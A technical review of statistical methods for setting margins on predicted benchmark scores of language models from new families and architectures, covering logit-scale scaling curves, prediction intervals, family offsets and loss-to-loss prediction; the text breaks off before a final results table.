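# Margins for Predicting the Capabilities of Models from New Families and Architectures

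## What is predicted, and when a release lies outside the data

Capability prediction uses the results of earlier language models to estimate how well a new one will do on a task before anyone tests it. Developers use these predictions to plan training runs. When they publish a model, they can also use them to make a safety statement that its ability at some dangerous task will not exceed a given level. That level is the stated bound, and the margin is the distance between it and the central prediction. Prediction works best when the new model resembles the earlier ones. If the developer has changed the design, the training text or how the model splits text into tokens, earlier models are a weaker guide and the margin should be wider.

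### From training compute to a score

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or with rewards for good answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a current example of both stages. The company pretrained two models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, fine-tuned separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, improved those by reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

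A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Analysts most often predict scores from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining. For an ordinary model, this is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, since each token requires roughly two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with seven billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens therefore uses about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

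Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, use the standard form, which can be written

loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

where E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training set become. The other two terms are power laws. If α is 0.3, a model with ten times the parameters has half the middle term.

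Scores need a different curve because they cannot go below 0 or above 1. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, they tend to follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat while the model fails at nearly everything, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, straighten this curve with the logit, which turns a score p into ln(p/(1−p)). The logit is 0 when p is one half, negative below that and positive above it. On this scale, the relation to log compute is roughly a straight line.

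To illustrate the change of scale, suppose family A scores 0.40 at 10²³ operations and gains 1.0 on the logit scale with each tenfold increase in compute. Family B gains at the same rate but is 0.5 higher on that scale at every level of compute.

| Training compute | A, logit | A, score | B, logit | B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | −0.41 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.59 | 0.64 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
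| 10²⁵ | 1.59 | 0.83 | 2.09 | 0.89 |
| 10²⁶ | 2.59 | 0.93 | 3.09 | 0.96 |

The gain per tenfold increase, 1.0 here, is the family slope. The constant 0.5 is family B's offset relative to A. The same offset equals twelve percentage points at the top of the table and three at the bottom, so it makes more sense to calculate margins on the logit scale and convert them to scores at the end.

Multiple-choice scores first need a correction for guessing. A model that guesses at random among four options scores 0.25 on average, and *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) starts its curve from that floor. A raw score of 0.40 is then 0.20 of the way from chance to a perfect score, and its logit is −1.39 instead of −0.41.

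### Families, and ways to fall outside them

The straight lines in the table are fitted to model families. Choshen and colleagues define a scaled model family as a set of models that differ only in their size and in the number of tokens they were trained on. The usual example is Llama-2, which Meta released with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Within a family, the architecture, tokenizer, training data and recipe stay the same, so a line through the smaller members has a fair chance of passing near the larger ones. The fitted families are those whose results went into a prediction. A release can lie outside them in several respects, and the extrapolation distance is its distance from them in all of these respects together.

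The simplest way for a release to lie outside the data is to use more compute than the models in it. Even within a family, prediction error grows with the size of the jump in scale. Choshen and colleagues tried to predict the loss of the 175-billion-parameter model in OPT, an older Meta family, using a scaling law partly borrowed from other work. Their prediction was off by 15% when they extrapolated from a 30-billion-parameter model and by 37% when they extrapolated from an 8.7-billion-parameter one.

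A change of architecture is harder to quantify. The most common one currently is the move from dense models to mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that a mixture-of-experts model replaces certain blocks of the network with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a gating function sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral-8x7B has 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion per token, which are called its active parameters. Newer models use a much smaller share. In Raschka's list of 75 models released up to mid-October 2026, *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, the active share ranges from 20.8% down to 2.9%. The largest, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token.

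Compute-based predictions depend on whether training compute is calculated from active or total parameters. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Its training compute is about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations if the formula uses active parameters and 3.2 × 10²⁶, some 33 times as much, if it uses total parameters. For family A in the table, that difference raises the predicted score by 1.5 on the logit scale, which would take a score of 0.40 to 0.75. Analysts normally use the active count because it tracks the arithmetic done, but the total may also affect what the model can learn.

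Even the active parameter count depends a little on how it is counted. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives 3.31 billion active parameters for its model without the input embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and 3.75 billion with it. This 13% difference is harmless, at about 0.05 on family A's scale. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is harder to handle. In Raschka's list, it uses 8 billion parameters per token while reading a prompt and 16 billion while writing an answer, but the simple formula takes only one parameter count.

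Loss per token is not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers, the fixed procedures that split text into tokens. Vocabularies differ widely in size. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained models with one of 50,257 entries and one of about 128,000. A larger vocabulary tends to pack more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict and raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss, converted from natural logarithms to bits, by the number of bytes in the original text, which does not depend on the tokenizer. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 per token and its tokens average 4.0 bytes, while another has a loss of 2.2 and its tokens average 4.8 bytes. The first comes out at 0.72 bits per byte and the second at 0.66, so the second predicts text better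 despite its higher loss per token. A larger vocabulary also usually lowers the token count in the compute formula, because the same text contains fewer tokens.

A release can also differ in its data mix, which is how much code, mathematics, web text or Hindi the developer put into pretraining. Choshen and colleagues cite a published comparison in which training on a different kind of data changed the loss by about 10%. Two models with the same overall loss can still be good at different things.

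A later release date is on this list because it stands in for improvements in data and training methods that nobody recorded as variables. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested its effect by fitting curves to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. The curves held up well on four of six benchmarks. On a set of hard mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the old curve more often than expected.

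Real releases tend to combine several of these changes. The Indic-first model has 128 routed experts in each expert layer and uses six of them per token. It mixes attention, the core mechanism of most language models, with Mamba layers, an alternative to attention. Its developers also added 32,000 entries to its vocabulary, which account for 172 million parameters. A curve fitted to dense English-language models would have to extrapolate along three or four dimensions at once.

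### An interval for the curve and an interval for the next model

Any fitted curve has uncertainty, and one can draw two quite different intervals around it. Textbooks have long covered the difference, but confusing the two intervals is probably the easiest way to state a bound that is far too tight.

Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a page from a statistics course, illustrates it with skin cancer mortality in 49 US states, which falls as one goes north. At 40 degrees latitude the fitted line gives 150 deaths per 10 million people. The 95% confidence interval is 144.6 to 155.6, and it concerns the average of all places at that latitude. The 95% prediction interval is 111.2 to 188.9, and it concerns a single place at that latitude, such as Chambersburg, Pennsylvania. It is seven times as wide. The reason lies in one term of the formula. Both intervals have the form

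estimate ± t × √(s² × k)

where t is a multiplier set by the confidence level and s² is the scatter of the individual points around the line. For the confidence interval, k is 1/n plus a term for the distance from the middle of the data. For the prediction interval, k is 1 plus those same two terms. With more data the confidence interval shrinks towards nothing, but the 1 stays, because individual places go on differing from their average however well one knows the average.

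The margin for a new model must cover how far a single model can fall from the average trend. A developer who fits a curve to hundreds of models may know that trend to within a point or two, but a new model can still land ten points off it. Some of this scatter is random. Choshen and colleagues report that retraining the same architecture from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%. When the new model comes from a new family, more of the scatter comes from differences between families than from chance.

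Medical statisticians have the same problem when they pool trials from different hospitals to predict what the next hospital will find. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* points out that a confidence interval gives the precision of the average effect, not how much individual studies differ. The formula in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* therefore adds the variance between studies to the squared error of the average before taking the square root. For model families, the corresponding term is the square of the between-family spread, where the spread is the standard deviation of the family offsets.

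A prediction interval's coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside it. A method with 95% coverage achieves this only on average over many repetitions. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) shows by simulation that with few studies, coverage varies greatly between individual intervals. Most cover nearly everything and some cover far too little, so a particular published interval can't be expected to contain 95 of the next 100 studies.

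A prediction interval can also be too narrow far from the data. The course page repeats its calculation at a latitude of 28 degrees, far south of most of the data. The confidence interval nearly triples in width there, from 11 deaths to 30, while the prediction interval widens only from 78 to 82. That small increase is right only if the line stays straight and the scatter stays the same, and Penn State restricts both formulas to values within the range of the data. A release with ten times the compute of any fitted model is outside that range, and the formula has no variable for how far a new architecture is from the fitted models.

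### Why only one kind of error breaks a bound

The intervals so far have two ends, but a safety statement needs only the upper one. ITRC's *Appendix A Upper Limits Used to Estimate Background Threshold Values*, written for regulators who must decide whether a soil sample is contaminated, uses a 95% upper prediction limit, a value that the next single observation will stay under with 95% confidence. This limit is somewhat lower than the top of a two-sided 95% interval, because it leaves 5% above it, while the two-sided interval leaves 2.5% on each side. In the skin cancer example, the top of the two-sided interval is 188.9 and the one-sided limit works out at about 182.5. A developer who quotes a "95% bound" should say whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

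The prediction for family A at 10²⁴ operations is 0.64. If the standard deviation for a new model is 0.4 on the logit scale, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.59 + 1.645 × 0.4 = 1.25, or a score of 0.78. The prediction would be about equally far off if the release scored 0.50 or 0.80, but only a score of 0.80 would exceed the bound.

Average accuracy figures don't show this asymmetry. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) fills in missing benchmark scores with a median error of 4.6 points, which is good, but the median counts errors in both directions alike. Half of the errors are larger than that, so if those were split evenly between the two directions, a quarter of all true scores would be more than 4.6 points above their predictions. Zhang and colleagues build the asymmetry into their fitting. To estimate the level that 98% of models stay under, they penalise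 a prediction that is too low about 49 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

Over-prediction also causes problems. A bound of 100% on every benchmark never fails but is useless, and a needlessly high bound may hold back a harmless model. A developer can correct this mistake later by measuring the model, but whether it can correct an under-prediction depends on the kind of release. If a company runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model or add a filter on the day someone finds it more capable than stated. DeepSeek-AI posted V4's weights (its parameter values) for anyone to download, and a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

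People who have the weights can also keep training them, so the bound has to cover what the model can do after further fine-tuning, which on some tasks is far more than it can do before. Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained models with the upper range of fine-tuned ones at equal compute. The pretrained models scored close to that range on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but well below it on hard mathematics and instruction following. A bound on dangerous reasoning tasks based on a pretrained model's own scores would therefore leave out much of what the model could do after fine-tuning.

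### Four views of how to predict across families

The simplest approach assumes that all families follow one law, each with its own offset. Cai and colleagues assume that performance improves with size and training tokens at the same rate in every family, and treat the offsets as random draws; Ruan and colleagues also let the rate vary between families. A second approach uses loss. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) estimates a model's loss on one dataset from its loss on another, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the training data largely determine that relation, while architecture and tokenizer have a minor effect. In a third approach, Zhang and colleagues fit the upper boundary of fine-tuned models' performance at a given compute, rather than typical performance. The fourth approach requires some results from the new family or model. Choshen and colleagues predict a larger model's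 performance from a single smaller model in its family and scaling parameters borrowed from other families, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict most of a new model's scores from five of them.

These views part on four questions, and the size of the margin depends on the answers:

- Do families differ by a constant? If their slopes differ as well, an offset measured on a small model will be wrong for a large one.
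- Does architecture matter once two models have the same loss? If it does not, a mixture-of-experts release can borrow the record of dense models trained on similar data.
- Do the known families represent the next one? Cai and colleagues call their families a working grouping and not a probability sample, and Zhang and colleagues accept that a new kind of recipe or architecture could push scores above their boundary.
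- How much do a few measurements add? For 27 models newer than the data used to predict them, Zeng and Papailiopoulos got to a median error of 4.8 points from five scores each, though those are scores of the model as its developer released it, before anyone else has trained it further.

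## One law for all families, with an offset for each

Compute alone is a poor guide to scores once the data include several families. Among the downloadable models listed by Ruan and colleagues, those trained with roughly 10²³ operations score from 27% to 64% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. The lowest score, barely better than guessing, is from Meta's OPT-66B, and the highest is from Yi-6B, made by the Chinese company 01.AI. All families may still follow a common law, in which scores depend on the same few underlying capabilities and families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. Data from all earlier families would then apply to a new one, and a forecaster would lack only the new family's offset.

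### Three equations

Ruan and colleagues start from a table of benchmark scores for 77 base models (pretrained models without fine-tuning) from 21 families. The eight benchmarks cover general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, school mathematics, programming and several languages. The families are varied and include the multilingual BLOOM, the code-trained StarCoder and Microsoft's Phi, whose training relies on synthetic text.

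The first equation connects the scores to the capabilities:

benchmark score = benchmark weights · S

S is a short list of numbers that describes one model, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The weights are the same for every family. To find them, Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which identifies the combination of scores on which models differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

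The family appears only in the second equation:

S = family slope × log(compute) + family offset

S has three components here, so each family has three slopes and three offsets. The third equation then leads from the capabilities to a harder task:

logit(task score) = task weights · S + constant

Two models with the same S should therefore do equally well on the task, even if one is a small model from an efficient family and the other is a large model from an inefficient one. The approach depends on this being true.

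The percentages above are only modest evidence for it. Principal component analysis chooses its components to fit the eight benchmarks, so the 97% isn't evidence about a ninth. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the first component is mostly a proxy for model size, and we would expect large models to beat small ones at nearly everything. Ruan and colleagues also found that the first component rises in a straight line with log compute within each family, with an R² (the share of variation that the line explains) above 0.9. But open families typically have three to five sizes, and with so few points R² can be high even when the trend isn't straight. If three models evenly spaced in log compute had capabilities of 0, 1.5 and 2, R² would be 0.92, although the second increase is only a third of the first.

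### Predicting from compute and predicting from other scores

These equations allow two kinds of prediction, which go wrong for different reasons.

A forecaster predicting from compute puts the number of training operations into the second equation and the result into the third. This requires the family's slope and offset. If nobody has tested a model from the family, the forecaster cannot estimate the offset and has to use an average over other families.

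To predict a finished model's score on a task from its other scores, one tests it on the simple benchmarks, works out S and applies the third equation directly. This does not require knowing the model's compute or family, so it works even for GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. The error then comes from the link between S and the task. The task weights may be off, or the task may need an ability that none of the simple benchmarks measures.

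Before training, developers can predict a model's capabilities only from compute. At release, running the model on eight ordinary benchmarks takes few resources, so a developer who states a bound then has little excuse for relying on compute alone.

Most of Ruan and colleagues' evidence is for predictions from other scores. In their main test, they fitted the equations to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. Llama-3, Qwen, Yi and CodeLlama have no models within that limit, so the test covers some unseen families as well as larger models. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, where earlier researchers had seen abilities appear suddenly with scale. Predictions from S closely matched the larger models' scores, even though most of the fitted models did little better than chance. Predictions from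 training compute were much worse.

They also tried two agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, in which a model has to act over many steps. They held out the top tenth of the models, which included GPT-4, and predicted their scores well from those of weaker models. When they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low, which is a problem for a developer who wants an upper bound.

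The most useful test for new families came in September 2024, when Ruan and colleagues compared the fitted curves they had published in May with 20 newer models from eight families. These included Llama-3.1-405B, the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V2, and Jamba, which combines attention with Mamba layers. The curves still held on the tasks where abilities had seemed to appear suddenly, but they were slightly off on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Nobody could have tuned the curves to these models, although four months is a short time for designs to change. Predicting from a model's own answers seems to work for new families in other settings too. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) held out whole families and predicted their models' full scores from answers to a tenth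 of the questions, with a typical error of about two points.

Kearns's results are less encouraging. For each of 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, he took five components from the other 18, fitted the link on the weakest 80% of scores and predicted the top 20%. The mean squared error on the logit scale was 1.47, against 3.56 when he predicted from parameter count, and the components did better on all 19 tasks. But a mean squared error of 1.47 means a typical miss of about 1.2 logits, the difference between a score of 0.50 and one of 0.77. The typical miss was 0.8 logits on the median task and 3.2 on the worst, a puzzle about the timing of events.

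All 19 tasks come from one benchmark, so each should be fairly easy to predict from the rest. A dangerous task may resemble the simple benchmarks much less. Measuring the release removes the family offset from the calculation, but the bound still needs a margin for the link between the simple benchmarks and the task. Some tasks need a far larger margin than others.

### Sloth: one small model to locate the offset

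Developers still need to predict from compute when they have trained a small model and want to know what a larger one will do. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of doing this.

The curve that David Owen proposed in 2024 is at one extreme, with a single intercept and slope for all families. It gives a prediction for any new family, but it doesn't distinguish efficient families from inefficient ones. The equations of Ruan and colleagues are at the other extreme, where each family has its own slope and intercept. Fitting both takes at least two models from the family, and two are hardly enough.

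When a line is drawn through only two points, noise in either point changes its slope. Suppose two models differ threefold in compute and each score has an error of 0.2 on the logit scale. Extending the line by another factor of ten in compute gives a prediction error of about 0.75. If the slope were already known from other families, a single model would determine the line and the error would stay at 0.2.

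Sloth therefore shares the slopes and gives each family its own offset:

skill = family offset + a × log(parameters) + b × log(tokens) + c × log(parameters) × log(tokens)

The coefficients a, b and c differ between skills but not between families. Shared weights turn the skills into benchmark scores through an S-shaped curve, either a standard sigmoid or a more flexible shape learned from the data. Because several benchmarks depend on the same skills, each extra family adds only three parameters to a three-skill model, compared with 12 if each of 12 benchmarks had its own compute line and family intercept.

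The law has separate terms for parameters and tokens because the same compute can train very different models. At about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, the fitted equation predicts the best reasoning score for a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 0.45 trillion tokens, but the best knowledge score for one with 2.15 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Both lie at the edge of the data, so they are better evidence of whether to favour parameters or tokens for each skill than of the best design. Still, a law based only on total compute would predict equal scores for these two models and would have to treat any difference between them as a family offset.

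Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks, with data on 30 families. A leave-one-family-out test fits the law to all families but one, predicts the omitted family, and repeats this for each family. Their version is easier because they kept the omitted family's smallest model in the data. Its scores serve as an anchor measurement, a result from the new family that is used to estimate its offset. They counted base models and their instruction-tuned versions (fine-tuned to follow requests) as separate families, but removed one from the data when they tested the other.

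On the older set of benchmarks, Owen's curve missed the larger Yi-1.5 models by 11.0 percentage points on average. Adding an offset for the family reduced the error to 2.3 points, and Sloth with four skills reduced it to 2.1, so nearly all of the improvement came from the offset. For BLOOM, the three errors were 5.3, 4.4 and 2.2 points, and most of the improvement came from Sloth's richer model. Anchoring predictions to a small model from the family can also make them worse. In one family, Owen's curve was off by only 2.6 points, while Sloth was off by 7.4. One small model helps only if models vary less around their family's line than families vary around the common line.

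In a second test the two smallest models of each family stayed in the data, which allowed a comparison with a separate line for each family. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Family tested | Own slope and offset | Sloth with two skills |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 20.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2 | 18.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen1.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Pythia | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
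| Yi-1.5 | 6.5 | 2.1 |

The shared slope is clearly more accurate here, but the result depends on the number of skills. With four skills, its error for DeepSeek-Coder rises to 11.5, higher than the error from the family's own line. The comparison shows that a slope borrowed from other families is usually less wrong than one estimated from two small models, but it doesn't prove that all families have the same slope.

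For some benchmarks, Sloth did about as well without family offsets. Some of the apparent efficiency in a compute-only law probably comes from how compute is split between parameters and tokens. A developer knows this split before release, so that part needs no margin.

Maia Polo and colleagues fit Sloth to the middle of the distribution, so none of these errors is an upper bound. When they adapted Ruan and colleagues' components to predict from compute, the curves were often too flat and underestimated the larger models in a family.

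### How large the offsets are

An offset on the logit scale becomes a multiple of compute if one divides it by the slope:

compute multiple = 10^(offset / slope per tenfold increase in compute)

Ruan and colleagues use this idea to express every model's capability as the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match it. A simplified version uses only MMLU. Llama-2-70B used ten times the compute of Llama-2-7B. After correction for guessing, their scores are 0.40 and −1.10 on the logit scale, so the score rises by about 1.5 for each tenfold increase in compute. Yi-6B scores 0.09, which the line through the two Llama-2 models reaches at 5.2 × 10²³ operations. Yi-6B used 1.08 × 10²³, so on MMLU it was about 4.8 times as efficient as Llama-2. Its accuracy is 18 percentage points higher than the Llama-2 line predicts for the same compute.

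The same calculation for four models, from the scores that Ruan and colleagues list, gives quite different answers on MMLU, on the common-sense test HellaSwag and on the programming test HumanEval:

| Model, compared with Llama-2 at equal compute | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | +18 points, 4.8× | −2 points, 0.6× | +2 points, 1.3× |
| Qwen-7B | +14 points, 3.6× | 0 points, 1.0× | +18 points, 10× |
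| CodeLlama-7B | −15 points, 0.1× | −18 points, 0.04× | +19 points, 11× |
| Phi-2 | +24 points, 14× | +4 points, 2.1× | +42 points, 220× |

The most extreme multiples are rough because they require extending the Llama-2 line well past its own models, but the pattern is clear enough. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama-2 further on code, gained a lot on programming but got worse elsewhere, so a family's efficiency varies by skill. Cai and colleagues, who treat offsets as random draws, likewise conclude that patterns specific to skills and families describe scaling better than one aggregate law does. A developer bounding a hacking score therefore can't use the offset from a general-knowledge test.

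Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate offsets from many more models, but by developer instead of by family. They fitted the logit of the MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing, to log compute, release period and developer for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the logit. The offsets of the ten major developers, relative to small ones, range from 0.28 for DeepSeek to 1.41 for Microsoft and Nvidia, which are equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.3 and about 60. The difference between these two offsets is about 28 percentage points in the middle of the scale. Some of the estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of around 0.7 for OpenAI and xAI.

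Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same developer. After Mertens and colleagues accounted for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile were still 41 times more compute-efficient than those at the 10th. Some of this gap is between families, because Llama, Llama-2 and Llama-3 all share Meta's offset, and some comes from fine-tuning and specialisation.

Offsets matter less for the best models, whose gains come mostly from compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute a gain of 2.9 on the logit scale to compute and only 0.3 to the developer between Llama-2-70B and GPT-4.5, the top scorers of the first and last periods. Among smaller models, however, the compute that major developers needed to reach a chance-corrected 15% on MMLU-Pro fell about fiftyfold over the same time. Many open releases are small, efficient models, so a bound based on their compute alone could be far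 too low.

Compute multiples are less stable than the offsets they are calculated from. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 1.10 for the smaller half of the major developers' models and 0.47 for the larger half. An offset of 1.0 on the logit scale therefore corresponds to 8 times the compute with the steeper slope and 138 times with the flatter one. This is another reason to set the margin on the logit scale and give the compute multiple only as an illustration.

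### What the margin would be

If families differ only by an offset, the margin for an untested family depends on the spread of offsets between families and the scatter of individual models around their family's line. In the figures from Mertens and colleagues, the ten developer offsets have a standard deviation of 0.36. If the remaining model effects follow a normal distribution, the 41-fold range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.50. The combined standard deviation is √(0.36² + 0.50²) = 0.62, which gives a rough one-sided 95% margin of 1.645 × 0.62, or about 1.0 on the logit scale.

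For family A in the earlier example, whose predicted score at 10²⁴ operations is 0.64, this puts the bound at 0.83. With the average slope of 0.79, that is equivalent to assuming that the release used about 19 times its actual compute. The calculation treats developers as if they were families and ignores uncertainty in the estimates, so it gives only a rough idea of the margin's size, but the margin is clearly too large to ignore.

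Because all families share a slope, the margin on the logit scale is the same at 10²⁶ operations as at 10²⁴, apart from the uncertainty in that slope, which many families help to estimate. A constant margin is probably too optimistic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also models capability as a shared slope on log compute plus an offset, and finds similar slopes for the first two Llama families, 0.18 and 0.20 on its own scale. But it notes that better training methods could change the slope, in which case a constant margin would be too small for large models.

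The margin in score also depends on the task, because a margin in compute has to be converted to a score using the slope of that task's curve. The fitted curves of Ruan and colleagues rise by about 1.0 on the logit scale with each tenfold increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute on AgentBench, but by 5.5 on three-digit subtraction. If a new family is five times as efficient as expected and the predicted score is 10% on both tasks, the true score would be about 18% on AgentBench and 84% on subtraction.

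The slope depends even on how the model is prompted. On GSM8K, the gain per tenfold increase in compute is 1.09 when the model answers directly and 2.04 when it first writes out its reasoning. At the compute of Llama-2-70B, the two curves give scores of 17% and 61%. A bound from the first curve would fail if a user asked the model to work step by step.

### What the offset leaves out of sight

An offset is what remains after the equation accounts for compute, or for parameters and tokens. Better data, a better recipe and leaked test questions can all produce the same offset. This does no harm if the same causes apply to the next model. But leaked questions would raise a family's score on that test and not on an unrelated dangerous task, while better data might raise both.

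Phi's seemingly extraordinary efficiency has a hidden cause. Ruan and colleagues point out that their compute figures leave out the operations other models used to write Phi's training text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* drops distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, from its compute analysis for a similar reason. An evaluator who saw only such a model's parameter and token counts would greatly underestimate its capabilities. The developer knows how it made the training data, and disclosing this would probably narrow the margin more than adding a decimal place to the compute estimate.

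A forecaster with no data from a new family can start from the average of the known offsets, but it would be better to raise the central prediction to account for the release date before adding the margin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers got four to five times more out of their compute each year, with wide uncertainty. Mertens and colleagues find a 7.5-fold gain between the first and last periods of their data, which is about 0.7 on the logit scale using their slope. Without an adjustment, an average over older families would therefore be too low for a typical new one, and part of the margin would be used to correct a predictable error.

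Fine-tuning is the hardest case for a bound on open weights. Ruan and colleagues studied prompting and left fine-tuning to future work. Sloth gives a base model and its instruction-tuned version separate offsets. They need separate offsets because, in Sloth's fits, instruction tuning greatly improves instruction following but has mixed effects on knowledge and reasoning. A version that somebody else fine-tunes after release is in effect another family with an unknown offset, even if the developer has measured the original model perfectly.

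## Predicting from loss, with the training data as the main difference

A family's offset on a compute curve depends on how low its models' loss is for the compute used, and on how much the models can do at that loss. Families differ a lot in the first, but nobody has to predict it for a finished model, because the loss can be measured by running the model on text it has not seen. If the second were the same for every family, predictions from loss would not need an offset. Supporters of the loss view think it is nearly the same for models trained on the same data.

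Pachocki (2026), writing for OpenAI as its chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers' many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text. He wants developers to compare models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Measuring a model's loss also avoids the risk of forecasting it from past trends. Using figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected weaker models than OpenAI got.

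### From one loss to another

The equation behind this view comes from *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, by Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues. They start from a variant of the standard scaling law:

loss = E + ((A / parameters)^(α/β) + B / tokens)^β

Q denotes the sum inside the outer brackets. It measures how far the model is from having unlimited size and data, and it shrinks towards zero as the model and its training data grow. E is the irreducible loss, which remains when Q is zero.

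Now take two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training data, and suppose that Q for the second dataset is always c times Q for the first. Then

loss₀ = E₀ + Q^β₀

loss₁ = E₁ + (c × Q)^β₁

Solving the first line for Q and putting the result into the second gives

loss₁ = E₁ + K × (loss₀ − E₀)^κ

where κ = β₁/β₀ and K = c^β₁. This is the shifted power law. Once one has subtracted the irreducible loss from each side, one loss is a power of the other. The standard form, with its two separate terms for parameters and tokens, does not lead here, because raising a sum of two power laws to the power κ does not produce another such sum.

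The assumption about Q is strong. It implies that the best model size for a given compute budget should be the same whatever the training data. This roughly holds in the fits to six datasets, which range from pure English to pure code: the best size grows as compute to a power between 0.50 and 0.52.

K is the gap between the loss and the irreducible loss on the second dataset when the same gap on the first dataset is 1. The exponent κ determines how the two gaps shrink relative to each other. If κ is 1, they shrink in proportion. If κ is above 1, equal reductions in the first loss bring smaller and smaller reductions in the second, and if κ is below 1, they bring larger and larger ones. Across pairs of training sets, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72.

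For a capability bound, the useful version relates two losses of the same model, one on its training text and one on a task. The task loss is the average negative log probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer after reading the question. Here E₁ is the lowest task loss that unlimited training on a given dataset could reach. For HellaSwag, the fitted E₁ is 2.08 after training on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and 2.48 after training on code, which implies that no amount of extra code would close the gap.

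The fitted values for FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational content, give these predictions. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, and MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

| Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag loss | MMLU-STEM loss | ARC-Easy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 3.05 | 3.76 | 4.75 |
| 2.47 | 2.56 | 3.04 | 3.72 |
| 2.22 | 2.33 | 2.54 | 2.91 |

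HellaSwag has a κ of 1.08, and its loss falls at almost the same rate as the training loss. ARC-Easy has a κ of 0.36, so its loss falls about twice as fast as the training loss between the first two rows and more than three times as fast between the last two. A straight line through the first two rows would predict an ARC-Easy loss of 3.20 in the last row instead of 2.91. That error is in the dangerous direction, because it makes the larger model look less capable than it is.

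### The test at twenty times the compute

Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted their curves to 528 small models, 88 for each dataset, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They then trained one model with 3.3 billion parameters on each dataset, using 10²¹ operations, about 20 times the largest budget in the fits. In the table above, the best models in the fits are near the middle row, and the large FineWeb-Edu model is near the bottom row.

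The curves between training losses passed close to the large models. For task losses, the test imitated a developer who has already trained a large model on FineWeb-Edu and is considering a switch to other data. The developer trains eight small models on the new data, relates their task losses to the training losses of matching FineWeb-Edu models, and reads off a prediction for a large model. These are the average errors, as a percentage of the true task loss:

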